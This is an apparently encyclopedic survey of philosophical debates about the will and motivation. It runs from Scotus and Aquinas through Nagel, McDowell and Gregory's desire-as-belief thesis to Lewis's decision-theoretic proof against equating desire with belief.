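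John Duns Scotus, a Franciscan who taught at Oxford and Paris around 1300, developed the best-known alternative. He agrees with Aquinas that people can't will something they have not thought of, and he allows that the intellect helps to cause what they will. But on his view the intellect only presents options, and the will determines which of them, if any, a person pursues.

Scotus supports this by contrasting the intellect with the will. The intellect cannot withhold assent from what is evident, so someone who understands a proof cannot refuse to believe its conclusion. If the will had to follow the intellect's verdict, its acts would be just as necessary, and nothing would be left for a person to control. Scotus thinks the will can always hold back. According to Bowlin, Scotus applies this even to happiness, which people in this life can think of without willing it.

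This is a serious difficulty for the claim in *De veritate* that people are free because they can judge their own judgements. The woman can reconsider whether the owner would mind, but if her intellect alone determines her new judgement, she has no more control over it than over the old one. If her will made her reconsider, Aquinas has to say that she first judged reconsidering to be good, and the same question arises about that judgement.

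Scotus also thought a free will needs more than one thing to aim at. He adapted Anselm of Canterbury's distinction between an inclination towards one's own advantage and an inclination towards justice. By justice he means loving things for their own worth. In his *Ordinatio* (II.6.2) he imagines an angel that has an intellect but wants only its own advantage. It would have to want whatever it understood to be most advantageous, and to want it as strongly as possible, much as an animal's appetite follows its senses. Scotus says nobody could blame such an angel for what it wanted. The inclination to justice makes a will free because it can restrain the desire for advantage.

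If the woman could want only what benefits her, she would work out whether the cash was worth more to her than a clear conscience, and the answer would determine what she did. Because she can also care about the owner's claim for its own sake, she can set that calculation aside.

Having two inclinations is not enough to make an agent free. Plato and Hume described people with conflicting motives, and in Hume's account the stronger motive wins. Scotus has to add that the will chooses which inclination to follow, so his case still rests on the claim that the will determines itself. A follower of Aquinas could also reject the comparison with the angel. Aquinas says that the will aims at the good in general, and someone with that aim can recognise that justice is good without asking what she will gain from it.

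### Whether such a choice is arbitrary

Defenders of Aquinas object that Scotus makes choice unintelligible. We understand why someone did something when we learn what seemed good to her about it. If her will could move without the guidance of her judgement about what is best, we could not explain why it moved one way rather than another. Her choice would be random, and a random event in her mind seems no more under her control than a necessary one.

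A voluntarist can partly answer this by pointing out that the intellect still supplies reasons. If the woman returns the wallet, she does it because the owner needs it, and if she keeps it, she does it because she could use the money. Either choice makes sense, so neither is like a twitch. But nothing explains why she acted on one reason rather than the other. This hardly matters with the two buses, but it matters much more with the wallet, because we want to know why an honest woman kept it, and "she could use the money" was just as true of the woman who gave it back.

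In his questions on Aristotle's *Metaphysics*, Scotus accepts that nothing further explains why the will acts as it does, except that it is that kind of cause. He compares it to heat, which warms things because it is heat. The comparison doesn't fully support his claim, because heat always warms. The fact that it is heat therefore explains why something got warmer, but the fact that the will is a will doesn't explain why a person chose one option over another, since that would be true whichever they chose.

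He could reply that everyone's explanations stop somewhere, as Aquinas's stop with God and Hume's with the passions people happen to have. This is fair, but those explanations end with something that explains why one outcome occurred and not its opposite. Voluntarists have to accept that a free choice has no such explanation, while their opponents have to accept that the woman who kept the wallet could not have returned it unless she had thought or felt differently. Which is worse depends largely on what one thinks blame requires.

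### Judging and deciding today

Several recent philosophers separate judging from deciding without relying on Scotus's view of freedom. In *Intellectual Isolation*, Fix quotes Derek Parfit as saying that we always face two questions, what we ought to do and what we shall do. When the woman concludes that she ought to return the wallet, she forms a belief but still has to decide whether to return it. R. Jay Wallace similarly holds that people can reach conclusions about their reasons and then choose in line with those conclusions or against them. This separation explains how she can get on one of two equally good buses, and how she can keep the wallet against her own judgement.

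Fix argues that the split makes it impossible to act *from* a judgement. A person who rescues someone to win praise may do exactly what duty requires, but she does not do it from duty. Fix thinks that people have reasons to act only if they can act from their recognition of those reasons. A nurse has a reason to give a patient medicine, but a penguin or a doorknob could not have one. So if judging and deciding are exercises of separate powers, something has to connect them, and Fix considers three candidates:

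- **A reason to decide as one judges.** Recognising this reason would be one more judgement, and the question was why judgements matter to decisions at all. Someone who doubts that you are her boss will not be convinced when you order her to obey you.
- **Reasons that govern both.** The woman should judge that she ought to return the wallet because the owner needs it, and she should decide to return it for the same reason. But then her decision answers directly to his need, and her judgement has no work to do.
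- **A will whose function is to follow judgement.** Fix finds versions of this in Wallace and in Gary Watson, who says that a will that ignores judgement fails to work as a will.

Fix thinks the last of these is the best available but still inadequate. He compares such a will to a sycophant who bases his decisions on a celebrity's opinions. The celebrity has no authority over the sycophant and would be just the same if he did not exist. In the same way, judgement would be complete without a will. There could be a creature that judged perfectly what people have reason to do but was by nature unable to act. Fix concludes that we cannot act from our judgements either, because they are exactly like that creature's.

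That last step is doubtful. A creature that could see but not move might see a ball coming exactly as a tennis player does, but it would not follow that the player does not act from what she sees. She differs from the creature in what she can do with what she sees. Fix would reply that judgement, unlike sight, is supposed to have authority over action. But the argument then depends on whether that authority must come from the nature of judgement alone, and defenders of a separate will can say that it comes from how will and judgement work together.

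Aquinas would reject the example. He argues in the *Summa* (I.19.1) that whatever has an intellect also has a will, because anything that can understand the good is inclined towards it. He treats intellect and will as distinct powers, but thinks no creature could have one without the other. Fix's objection therefore has more force against philosophers who treat a judgement about reasons as one more belief about the world.

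Fix himself proposes that practical reason *is* the human will, a view he traces partly to Kant. Its work includes acting as well as working out what to do. If the woman's aim is to reach the owner's house, either bus will take her there, so she completes her reasoning by boarding one and needs no extra power to break the tie. Fix compares weakness of will to losing an arm. The fact that an arm can come off does not show that a body is an arm and a torso that happened to be together. The comparison explains why judging one thing and doing another is a *failure*, but not what made the woman fail on this occasion, which is what Augustine wanted to know.

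Marcus, in *Wanting and Willing*, reaches a similar view by distinguishing two ways of wanting to do something. One is to feel like doing it, because the thought of it is pleasant. A man in an Indian restaurant imagines the lamb biryani, decides he wants it and orders it. It tastes just as he expected, but he does not enjoy it. Marcus says the man was wrong about what he wanted.

The other way of wanting to do something comes from judging that one should do it. Suppose the same man gives $50,000 to Doctors Without Borders because of its good work, and soon afterwards wishes he had kept the money for an alligator-leather jacket. His regret does not show that he was wrong about wanting to give. He knew he wanted to give because he had concluded that he should, and he did not have to predict whether giving would please him.

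Marcus holds that desires based on pleasure influence the will, whereas desires that come from judgement *are* the will. A strong craving can outweigh a weaker one. But someone who judges that she should return a wallet has concluded that it should be done however much she feels like keeping the money, so her judgement is not weighed against that feeling. If all goes well, her judgement is already her will, and she does not need to make a further decision to return the wallet.

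A Humean could say that the donor wanted to relieve suffering when he gave and wanted the jacket more a week later. Sinhababu's account of desire does not require people to enjoy the results of what they do. Marcus's evidence is about how people know what they want, and people could discover a desire they already had by thinking about what they should do.

The voluntarist's question of whether the will is distinct from judgement also remains. Marcus says that judgement becomes will only "in the ideal case", and that a person who gives in to temptation shows weakness of will while one who resists it shows will power. If two women make the same judgement about a wallet and feel the same temptation, but only one has the will power to return it, then will power seems to be something besides judgement and pleasure.

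## Modern views on which a belief can move us

Many present-day philosophers who reject Hume's account of motivation also do without a separate will. They think that when the woman with the wallet judges that she ought to return it, her judgement can explain why she does so, whatever she wanted beforehand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Thomas Nagel, John McDowell and Jonathan Dancy among these anti-Humeans and notes that they disagree about how moral beliefs motivate. Some think the belief produces a desire and the two move her together, while others think the belief moves her directly. Alex Gregory defends a more recent view, that a desire is itself a belief.

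### Beliefs that produce desires

Immanuel Kant held that pure reason can be practical, meaning that it can determine what people do without relying on anything they already want. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), he describes a man who claims that he cannot resist his lust when he has the chance to satisfy it. Kant thinks the man would obviously control himself if he knew he would be hanged on a gallows outside the house as soon as he had finished. Kant then imagines that the man's ruler threatens to hang him unless he gives false evidence against an honest man. The man may not dare to say that he would refuse, but he has to admit that he *could*. Kant concludes that the man knows he can refuse because he knows that he ought to.

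Hume can easily explain why the man controls his lust, since the man loves his life more. When the ruler threatens him, his love of life gives him a motive to lie, and Kant thinks that only the moral law can oppose it. But the man may also hate the thought of an innocent person's death, and his confidence that he could refuse is not evidence of what would move him if he did. Kant expected such doubts, and in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) he grants that experience cannot provide one certain example of someone acting from duty alone, because hidden self-love may always have been the real cause. He also says that nobody can explain how pure reason can be practical. His case rests instead on people's awareness that the moral law binds them, which he calls a fact of reason and does not try to derive from anything else.

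Kant gives feeling a part in moral action. He says that when a person recognises that the moral law binds her, the recognition humbles her self-conceit and produces a feeling of respect, which differs from every other feeling because reason alone causes it. Interpreters disagree about whether respect moves people to act or is only how it feels when the law moves them. Either way, Kant thinks that the feeling follows the moral judgement, whereas Hume thought that moral judgements rest on feelings of approval.

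In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Nagel accepts that a desire accompanies every intentional action, but he denies that this supports Hume. He calls a person's hunger an unmotivated desire, because a lack of food causes it but is not the person's reason for it. If the person then finds nothing appetising in the fridge and wants to go shopping, Nagel calls that desire motivated, because the person has a reason for it and could state it.

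Hunger can motivate a desire to shop, as Hume would expect. Nagel argues that a belief could motivate a desire too. If a woman returns a wallet because she believes that its owner needs it, we can say that she wanted to return it. But perhaps we can say this only because the owner's need moved her, and it does not follow that she had to have the desire before his need could move her.

Nagel's best evidence comes from prudence. Suppose a man will move to Rome next spring and will then have good reason to speak Italian. He takes lessons now, although they bore him. If only present desires could give him reasons, his future reason would give him no reason to study today unless he already cared about next spring. A passing whim about next spring, however, would give him a reason to act today, even if he knew that by then the whim would be gone and he would have reason to undo what he had done.

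Nagel finds both results hard to believe. He thinks the belief that one will have a reason can itself move a person, because people see the present as one of many equally real times in their lives. Someone who agreed that he would need Italian in the spring but felt no motivation to prepare would be treating his future self as a stranger. Nagel extends the argument to other people. If the woman sees herself as one of many equally real people, she will see the owner's need as a reason for her to help, just as she would see her own need as a reason for others to help her.

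A Humean will say that the man wants his life to go well, including next spring. This explains the lessons and also why people differ, since those who never save for retirement may care less about their later years. Nagel has to call such people irrational, though it is not obvious that they have reasoned badly. But the Humean still has to explain where the desire for one's future good comes from, which is the difficulty Reid raised.

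Nagel's distinction between motivated and unmotivated desires helps to show that beliefs could produce desires, but not that those desires contribute nothing once they exist. A desire that has a reason behind it can still help to move someone to act. If a man takes out a loan to buy a car, the loan explains why he has the money, but he still pays with the money.

In "Skepticism about Practical Reason" (1986), Christine Korsgaard separates doubts about what reason requires from doubts about whether reason can move people. Hume seems to argue that reason cannot move people, but Korsgaard thinks his argument works only if he is already right about what reason requires. He recognises only demonstration and reasoning about causes as forms of reasoning. If there were also a principle of reason that people should return what belongs to others, his argument would not rule out that this principle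 could move them.

Korsgaard argues that genuine reasons must be able to move people *so far as they are rational*, and that rage, grief or exhaustion can stop people from being rational. On her view, the fact that many people accept moral principles and fail to act on them does not show that those principles cannot motivate. People also fail to act on their reasoning about means and ends. A man who wants to keep his teeth, and knows that only a dentist can save them, may still not call one, but nobody concludes from this that working out the means to an end never moves anyone.

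Korsgaard does not claim to have found a principle of reason that goes beyond means and ends. Her argument also does not refute Sinhababu's version of the Humean theory, because his claim is about what causes what in human minds and is not derived from a view about what reason requires. If psychologists found that people never form new desires by reasoning unless they start from old ones, Korsgaard could say that people are less rational than they might be. But it would still be false that the woman's judgement moved her by itself.

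In later work Korsgaard responded to Mackie's doubt that anything in the world could both direct and motivate people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she answered that people and other animals do both. If the owner came running and shouted for his wallet, he would direct the woman to return it and motivate her to do so. The entry reports that most philosophers find this idea elusive, including those who sympathise with Kant. A Humean would also ask why the same shout makes a thief run faster instead of returning the wallet.

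### Beliefs that move people directly

McDowell thinks that an honest woman's view of the situation is enough to explain why she took the wallet to its owner's door. In "Are Moral Requirements Hypothetical Imperatives?" (1978) and "Virtue and Reason" (1979), he argues that virtuous people see situations differently from others. Two women could both know that the wallet holds cash and that the card has an address on it, but only the honest one sees the owner's loss as what matters. McDowell says that the owner's claim *silences* the attraction of the money, so that she does not count it even as an outweighed reason to keep the wallet.

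The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes McDowell's account as a refined version of the view that beliefs produce desires. But McDowell follows Nagel in holding that we can credit a person with a desire *because* her view of the situation moved her, so he does not treat the desire as a further cause.

His case depends on our being able to make sense of her action without mentioning a desire. A Humean can reply that we leave the desire out because it is obvious, just as people blame a fire on a dropped match without mentioning the oxygen. According to the encyclopedia entry, Humeans also argue that if beliefs were enough to motivate, people with the same beliefs would have the same motivation. McDowell answers that the two women do not have the same beliefs, because the honest one sees something that the other misses.

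In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith observes that a person can lose the motivation to do what he thinks right, for example when he is in despair, and still believe that it is right. Smith argues that if one state can disappear while the other remains, they are separate states. For instance, a man who has visited lonely neighbours every Sunday for years might stop caring one winter. He still believes that he ought to go, and he can still say which neighbour is most isolated, but he stays at home.

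McDowell would say that the man no longer sees what he used to see. He repeats the old words, but his sense of his neighbours' loneliness has dulled, as someone may go on calling a joke funny after hearing it too often. This answer is coherent but hard to test. If the only sign that the man's view has changed is that he has stopped visiting, the answer is no better supported than a Humean's claim that a calm passion is present whenever someone seems to act on judgement alone. McDowell would have a better case if the man had also begun to miss signs of distress he used to notice immediately. If the man noticed as much as ever and could teach a new volunteer what to look for, it would be hard to deny that he had kept the belief.

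Margaret Little defends McDowell's position in "Virtue as Knowledge" (1997). She and McDowell hold that a moral belief is certain to motivate only when it belongs to a full understanding of the situation and of how to live. Someone may believe that he ought to visit a friend and have no motivation to do so, but this does not show that a person with the full understanding could also lack motivation. Little also defends besires, which are single states that are both beliefs and desires, against Smith's charge of incoherence. She argues that a besire can have its two directions of fit towards different things.

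But few people fully understand how to live. If belief alone reliably moves only those few, most ordinary honest acts need another explanation, which Humeans already offer.

Dancy accepts that the man's belief may have stayed the same. In *Moral Reasons* (1993) he argues that a belief can supply all the motivation on one occasion and none on another. When the man visits, two beliefs move him, one about how things are for his neighbours and one about how things would be if he went. Dancy agrees that he wants to go, but thinks his wanting to go just is his being motivated, not a further state that motivates him.

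A Humean will ask what was different that winter, and suspect that the man had lost a desire. Dancy can answer that a condition may be necessary for a belief to motivate someone without being part of what motivates him. The man has to be awake to visit anyone, but being awake is not one of his motives. Whether this answer succeeds depends on what he lost. If he lost interest in everything, including his food, his earlier good spirits may have been a background condition like being awake. If he still went fishing every week and had stopped caring only about his neighbours, what he lost seems much more like a desire.

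### The view that desires are beliefs

Dancy and his Humean critics disagree about whether the belief or the desire moves us to act, but this dispute disappears if the two are the same state. In *Might desires be beliefs about normative reasons for action?*, Gregory argues that to desire to do something is to believe that one has normative reason to do it. On this view, a man who wants to read a novel believes that he has a reason to read it, perhaps that it will be fun. If he has lost his scarf and believes that he has a reason to buy another, he thereby wants to buy one. The reason he believes he has may be weaker than the reasons against, and it need not be moral.

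Gregory developed the view in his 2021 book *Desire as Belief*. As a reviewer for the journal *Mind* explains, he compares desire with disbelief. To disbelieve a rumour is to believe that it is false, not to have some special attitude towards it. Gregory thinks that wanting something to happen is likewise just believing that one has a reason to bring it about.

Gregory's main argument takes one premise from Humeans, that only desires can motivate people, and one from anti-Humeans, that beliefs about one's own reasons can motivate people. If both are right, those beliefs are desires. In *Are All Normative Judgments Desire-Like?*, Gregory (2017) compares this form of argument with inferring that H2O is water because H2O can quench thirst and only water can. The premises are about what states *can* do, so examples of people who fail to act on their judgements do not refute them. Elsewhere he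 says that desire is related to motivation as beer is to drunkenness, since beer does not always make people drunk.

Noncognitivists argue similarly that all normative judgements are desires and none are beliefs in the ordinary sense. Gregory replies with examples of judgements about what other people should do. If Jane thinks that Jeff ought to buy his child a birthday present, that judgement alone cannot make her do anything. She may help Jeff buy the present, but only if she also judges that *she* ought to help people do their duty. You can even think that a stranger ought to save his mother at the expense of yours and not want him to do it at all. Gregory can allow for this because he identifies desires only with beliefs about one's own reasons.

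The argument needs both premises, and each has opponents. A Humean such as Sinhababu will say that the woman's belief about her reasons moves her only because she also wants something, perhaps to do what she has reason to do. Those who think that beliefs move people directly will deny that only desires motivate. A review of *Desire as Belief* gives an example in which Cassandra asks Kunal whether he wants to help at a soup kitchen. Kunal says that he is exhausted and does not much want to, but that he thinks he has most reason to help, so they should go. His belief seems to motivate him as a desire would, though he says he has little desire to help.

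In a similar case from Gregory, Tabatha has awful teeth but insists that she does not want to see the dentist. Yet she might phone the surgery and say, quite naturally, that she wants to see the dentist today. Gregory concludes that when she said she did not want to go, she only meant that she did not want the pain. Kunal might likewise say afterwards that he had wanted to help but the kitchen had closed early. Kunal's creator suggests that people use "want" both for any state that gives them a goal and for something narrower, which Kunal lacks. If that is right, we cannot tell from ordinary talk about wanting whether his belief was a desire.

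### Direction of fit, hunger and other animals

Gregory, like Little, holds that one state can be both a belief and a desire, although the two differ in direction of fit and so may seem incompatible. He also explains why we have two words for this state. On his account, people call it a belief when they have its evidence in mind and a desire when they are thinking of what it leads someone to do. He compares this to using different names for a penknife that has several tools.

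Hunger is a more obvious problem for the view that desires are beliefs, because people don't become hungry by reasoning. Gregory replies that the word "hunger" covers both a feeling, mostly in the abdomen, and a desire to eat. The two usually occur together, but people order dessert when they are full, and someone on a religious fast might feel hungry without wanting food. He grants that the feeling is not a belief. He says the desire to eat is the belief that one has a reason to eat, and the feeling is often that reason.

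This works better for the dessert than for the fast. Many people who fast would say they badly want to eat but have decided not to. Gregory can say that they take their hunger to be some reason to eat and their religion to be a stronger reason against it. But a devout person might be convinced that hunger is no reason at all to eat during a fast, and she could probably still want to eat.

Gregory also has to account for what rats and other animals want. According to the reviewer of *Desire as Belief*, Gregory identifies beliefs about reasons by their role in a person's thinking. They respond to beliefs about what is good and about means to ends, and they lead to action and to further beliefs about reasons. Human desires play this role, but the corresponding states in many animals play it only roughly, because people are far better at working out means to ends. Gregory therefore credits these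 animals with states that are *like* desires. He denies that human beings have the same primitive desires as other animals, with reasoning added on top.

This makes the explanation of behaviour less uniform. If a hungry dog and its hungry owner both go to the kitchen, a Humean can explain both actions in the same way, whereas Gregory needs a different kind of state for each. He claims only that desires and beliefs about means explain all *human* behaviour, so he does not contradict himself. But he recommends that claim for its simplicity, and a theory that also covered the dog would be simpler.

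### Wanting what one sees no reason to do

Apart from David Lewis's formal proof, which concerns degrees of belief, the main objections to Gregory are examples in which someone seems to have a desire without the corresponding belief about reasons, or the belief without the desire. In *Are Desires Beliefs about Normative Reasons?*, Archer imagines Sam, a psychopath who enjoys torturing small animals. A university course convinces Sam that everyone has a reason not to do what morality prohibits, and by the end of term he is certain that he has a reason to stop. But he feels no more empathy than before and has no desire to stop. Gregory might say that Sam does have the desire but that it never motivates him. Archer replies that even if some desires never motivate, nothing about Sam suggests that he has such a desire.

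Archer stipulates that Sam lacks the desire and argues that such a person is conceivable. This would refute a claim about what the word "desire" means. But the *Mind* reviewer doubts that the identity of desire and belief, if it holds, follows from the concept of desire. It might be more like the identity of water and H2O, which people could not have discovered by thinking about the meaning of "water". In that case it matters whether people like Sam exist, which an invented example cannot show.

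In Archer's other example, a man believes that there can never be a reason to do something wrong, and that it would be wrong to sabotage a colleague's project out of resentment at her success. For a moment he wants to do it anyway, but he is horrified and resists. If his desire is a belief that he has a reason to sabotage the project, he holds contradictory beliefs and is irrational even though he resists. Archer thinks that merely feeling tempted is not irrational. Smokers who are trying to quit don't raise this problem, because they can consistently believe that there is a reason to smoke and a reason not to.

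Gregory discusses ascetics who believe that pleasure is not a significant reason to do anything but who sometimes give in to a particular pleasure. He suggests that their general belief conflicts with their beliefs about particular cases, a common kind of inconsistency. The resentful man might be like them. The *Mind* reviewer gives an example that is harder to explain in this way. A person who has been working in the hot sun sees a vat of red paint that looks like a strawberry smoothie, one of her favourite treats. She knows that it would taste awful and is convinced that she has no reason to drink it, yet she feels strongly drawn to it. Her belief is about this particular paint, so she has not just failed to apply a general theory. Gregory could say that she is thirsty and has no desire to drink the paint, but she is attracted by how delicious it looks, which is more than a bodily feeling.

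### How well desires respond to evidence

Gregory argues that desires respond to evidence about reasons, and he counts this in favour of his view. Someone deciding whether she wants a spare plane ticket to China will consider the sights, the food and the weather. A person who wants a third coffee before noon may stop wanting it when she remembers that it will make her feel sick.

McCormack (2023), in *Desire-as-belief and evidence sensitivity*, replies that desires respond to evidence much less reliably than beliefs do. We expect someone to stop believing that the bank is open once she is shown that it is closed, but we are not surprised if she still wants a third coffee after being shown that it would do her no good. People sometimes cling to beliefs too, so the difference is one of degree, but McCormack thinks it is systematic. If desires were beliefs, we would be wrong to expect them to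 respond so much less reliably to evidence.

McCormack considers the possible answer that beliefs about reasons are more prone to irrationality than beliefs about, say, banks. This would explain why desires lag behind other beliefs. But if desires *are* beliefs about one's own reasons, they should respond to evidence as well as those beliefs do, and they seem not to. The coffee drinker may stop believing that she has a reason to drink coffee as soon as she remembers feeling sick, and still want it an hour later. Gregory could insist that she still holds the belief, but her craving would then be the only evidence that she does. McDowell faced the same difficulty with the man who stopped visiting his neighbours.

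McCormack prefers the view that a desire resembles a perception. On this view, a desire presents something as good and can keep doing so after the person has judged otherwise, just as two lines can still look unequal to someone who knows they are the same length. Gregory objects that illusions do not respond to evidence at all. He accepts that beliefs can affect how things look, since hearing about snakes may make a vine look like a snake. But hearing that there are no snakes nearby might have the same effect, so the change is not a rational response to evidence.

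McCormack answers that learning something can change how things appear in a more orderly way. In one type of eucalyptus forest, the saplings have round leaves and the mature trees have long ones. A visitor sees two species until a friend explains that the leaves change shape as the trees grow. Then she sees young and old trees of a single species. Similarly, a vegan who learns that marshmallows contain gelatine may find them repulsive from that moment. Her new belief has changed what she thinks she would be eating, and so how the prospect strikes her, without her inferring disgust from a premise about gelatine.

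On this account, judging that an act is good does not by itself make a person want to do it. The woman at the bus stop could change her desires by reasoning about how the owner will manage without his card, and returning the wallet might then start to appeal to her. But if it still did not appeal to her, her judgement that she should return it would not be a desire to do so. This is close to Moss's reading of Aristotle, in which imagination presents things as good.

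### Whether desires are evaluations at all

McCormack and Gregory agree that to want something is to see something in its favour. Hume would have rejected this, since he thought that passions represent nothing, and some recent philosophers also reject it. David Velleman argued in 1992 that Satan could want what he considers evil. Gregory can allow for this because his thesis is about reasons, not goodness, and Satan presumably thinks he has reasons to do evil. But Gregory has to deny that Quinn's man with the radios wants them on, because the man sees nothing worthwhile in turning them on. A philosopher who identifies desires with dispositions to act can say that the man does want this.

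Gregory's best reply is that a desire makes it rational to act, which a bare disposition does not. Vernon wants a milkshake and Jordan does not, although both would enjoy one equally. Gregory thinks Vernon's desire gives him a reason, which Jordan lacks, to get one. If Vernon were merely disposed to get milkshakes, as the other man is disposed to turn on radios, we could predict that he would go to the counter but not explain why going was sensible. If his desire is a belief that he has a reason to get one, we can also explain why going was sensible, because it makes sense for people to act on what they take their reasons to be.

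A Humean could accept that Vernon's desire gives him a reason without agreeing that the desire is a belief about reasons. The *Mind* reviewer also thinks that Gregory ties rationality too closely to desire. On Gregory's view, how strongly people want something depends on how weighty they believe the reason for it is. So if a man strongly wants a latte and only weakly wants to spend the same money on food for a homeless person, buying the latte seems to be the rational choice, other things being equal. The reviewer suggests that a desire may only make an action intelligible, a weaker claim that does not require desires to be beliefs.

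Hazlett (2024), in *The Epistemology of Desire and the Problem of Nihilism*, also treats desires as evaluations but does not identify them with beliefs. He argues that goodness is to desire what truth is to belief, so that a desire is accurate only if its object is good. If Hazlett is right, a man can be wrong to want revenge even if he knows exactly what it will involve and how to get it, which Hume denied.

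This creates a problem for people who think that nothing matters. According to a summary of Hazlett's *The Epistemology of Desire and the Problem of Nihilism* from WashU, where he teaches, it seems irrational for such people to care about anything, since their own view implies that all their desires are inaccurate. Hazlett answers that it is irrational to believe something you believe is not true, but not to desire something you believe is not good. Someone who thinks that nothing matters can therefore want a cup of tea without being irrational.

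In his review of *The Epistemology of Desire and the Problem of Nihilism*, Gregory (2026) calls the book excellent and describes the thought behind the problem of nihilism, that some desires might still be all right even if nothing were good (Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, 2026). His own theory makes this thought hard to defend. If wanting tea is believing that one has a reason to drink it, a person who wants tea but believes that there are no reasons has inconsistent beliefs.

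Gregory could accept this result and say that people rarely keep believing that nothing matters once they want something. But if Hazlett is right that wanting the tea is not irrational, then the man who was briefly tempted to sabotage his colleague and the woman who longed to drink the paint may well not have been irrational either. Desires could then be mistaken, as beliefs can, without being beliefs.

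## David Lewis's proof against equating desire with belief

The objections to Gregory mostly rely on intuitions about whether an imagined person really wants something. The American philosopher David Lewis instead tried to prove, using decision theory (the mathematical theory of rational choice), that a rational person cannot keep the strength of her desires equal to the strength of her beliefs about what is good. He made the argument in two articles in the journal *Mind*, "Desire as Belief" (1988) and "Desire as Belief II" (1996).

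Lewis was a Humean who used "desire" in the broad sense. If someone grits his teeth and votes to appoint a disagreeable candidate because he believes this would be best, Lewis credits him with a desire to hire the best candidate. The desire lacks warmth, as Hume's calm passions do. If cold desires count as desires, anti-Humeans have to say that some desires are beliefs about what is good, or that such beliefs necessarily bring desires with them. Lewis tried to state that claim mathematically and refute it.

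### Credence and desirability

Lewis worked with a decision theory that Richard Jeffrey published in 1965. It uses two sets of numbers to describe a rational person. Her credence in a proposition A, written C(A), is her degree of belief that A is true. It ranges from 0, if she is certain that A is false, to 1, if she is certain that A is true.

The desirability of A, or V(A), measures how much she wants A to be true. It is the average value of the ways A could come true, weighted by how likely each is if A is true. Suppose A is "the man on the card gets the wallet back". The woman thinks that if he does, there is a 0.9 chance he will keep it safe, which she values at 0.8, and a 0.1 chance he will soon lose it again, which she values at 0.2. Then V(A) is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.74.

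When she learns something, she updates her credences by *conditionalising*. Her new credence in any proposition is the credence she already had in it on the supposition that the evidence was true. If she gave 0.5 to A and 0.3 to A and B both being true, then on learning A she gives B a credence of 0.3 ÷ 0.5, or 0.6. In *Why Conditionalize*, Lewis defends this rule by arguing that someone who plans to respond to evidence in any other way will accept bets that each seem fair to her but together lose her money whatever happens.

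### The proof

Lewis attacks the thesis that a rational person desires any proposition A exactly as much as she believes A*, the proposition that it would be good if A were true. The thesis says that V(A) = C(A*) whatever her credences are, where V measures desirability and C measures credence. If a woman is 0.6 sure that it would be good for a man to get his wallet back, then on this thesis she wants him to get it back to degree 0.6. To compare the two, Lewis measures desirability from 0 to 1, which he can do because the choice of scale is partly arbitrary.

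The 1988 proof covers evidence that shifts a person's credences without making her certain of anything. As Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, explain, such a shift changes C(A*) according to a linear function but changes V(A) according to a ratio of two linear functions, so the two come apart. Lewis later thought this needlessly complicated. Williams (2010), in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, sets out the simpler version from 1996, which runs:

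1. Before the woman learns anything, the thesis says that V(A) = C(A*).
2. She learns that A is true. V(A) stays the same, because it was already an average over cases in which A is true, and learning A does not change how likely those cases are relative to one another.
3. The thesis must also hold of her new state of mind, so V(A) now equals her new credence in A*, which is C(A* given A).
4. So C(A*) = C(A* given A).

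This means that A and A* are independent, so learning A gives her no evidence about A*. Her starting credences could have been anything, so A and A* would have to be independent for every rational person at all times. But new evidence can easily make independent propositions dependent. Suppose the woman has the credences in the middle column below. A trustworthy friend who knows the man then tells her that at least one of A and A* is true, without saying which. This rules out the case in which neither is true, and she divides its 0.2 among the other cases in proportion to the credence she already gave each.

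| | Before | After learning "A or A*" |
|---|---|---|
| A and A* both true | 0.3 | 0.375 |
| A true, A* false | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| A* true, A false | 0.3 | 0.375 |
| Neither true | 0.2 | 0 |
| C(A*) | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| C(A* given A) | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Her credence in A* rises because her friend has ruled out a case in which A* is false. C(A* given A) does not change, because he has not ruled out any case in which A is true. V(A) stays at 0.6 for the same reason. The thesis was true of her before and is now false, although she has only learned something and updated correctly. Hájek and Pettit add that it does not help to make V(A) roughly equal to C(A*), or proportional to it, since the gap can be large and go in either direction.

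Williams doubts that every proposition can be learned by itself, and the friend's message is strange, but independence also fails in more ordinary situations. Suppose that the woman hands the wallet to a police officer who knows the man and will pass it on only if that would be good. She is still 0.6 sure that it would be good, but if she heard that the man had received the wallet, she would be certain. The example also suggests why the proof works. V(A) measures how good things would be *on the supposition* that A is true, so it takes into account what A would reveal about the officer's opinion, while C(A*) does not include that supposition.

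### Goodness on the supposition that A is true

One remedy is to make the belief conditional on A. Huw Price proposed in 1989 that V(A) equals C(A* given A), and Campbell discusses this proposal in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'* (2017). In the table, both numbers are 0.6 before and after the friend speaks.

Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, replaced the probability that A is good with A's *expected* goodness. He sorts the ways the world could be by how good they are, then averages these degrees of goodness, weighting each by how likely it is if A is true. If the woman thinks that returning the wallet gives a 0.7 chance of a world that is good to degree 10 and a 0.3 chance of one that is good to degree 2, she should want to return it to degree 7.6. According to Bradley and Stefánsson (2016), in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, this equation follows from Jeffrey's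 formula once we sort the worlds this way. But Nissan-Rozen (2015), in *A triviality result for the "desire by necessity" thesis*, presents a proof that the equation can hold together with three other reasonable conditions only in trivial cases, so its defenders have to give up at least one of those conditions.

Broome thinks that Humeans and anti-Humeans should both accept his equation, because it leaves open what makes one world better than another. A Humean can say that a world's goodness ultimately depends on what people desire, and an anti-Humean can deny this. The equation is therefore easier to defend than the one Lewis attacked, but it gives much less support to the claim that belief can direct action.

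Lewis did not try to refute a related view, that V(A) is the probability, given A, that something objectively good happens. He called it a form of anti-Humeanism but "not the right form", and he argued that Price's proposal amounts to the same thing. In Campbell's reconstruction, the problem is that this view makes all rational people with the same evidence and the same starting credences want the same things, whereas many anti-Humeans claim only that each person's desires depend on her own beliefs about what is good. Plato might have welcomed the stronger view, since he held that everyone wants what really is good. A Humean could also recognise much of it, because a person would have one permanent desire, for the good, and her other beliefs would tell her what served it. Hume would object only to the claim that reason requires her to have that desire.

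### Goodness that changes with the agent

In Lewis's thesis, A* is the same proposition whatever a person's credences are. Hájek and Pettit suggest letting it vary with the person's credences and desires. After the friend speaks, the woman's credence in the old A* is 0.75, but "it would be good if he got the wallet back" might now express a different proposition, in which her credence is 0.6. The proof concerns one person before and after she learns something, so what she means by "good" has to change as she learns, not just differ from what other people mean by it.

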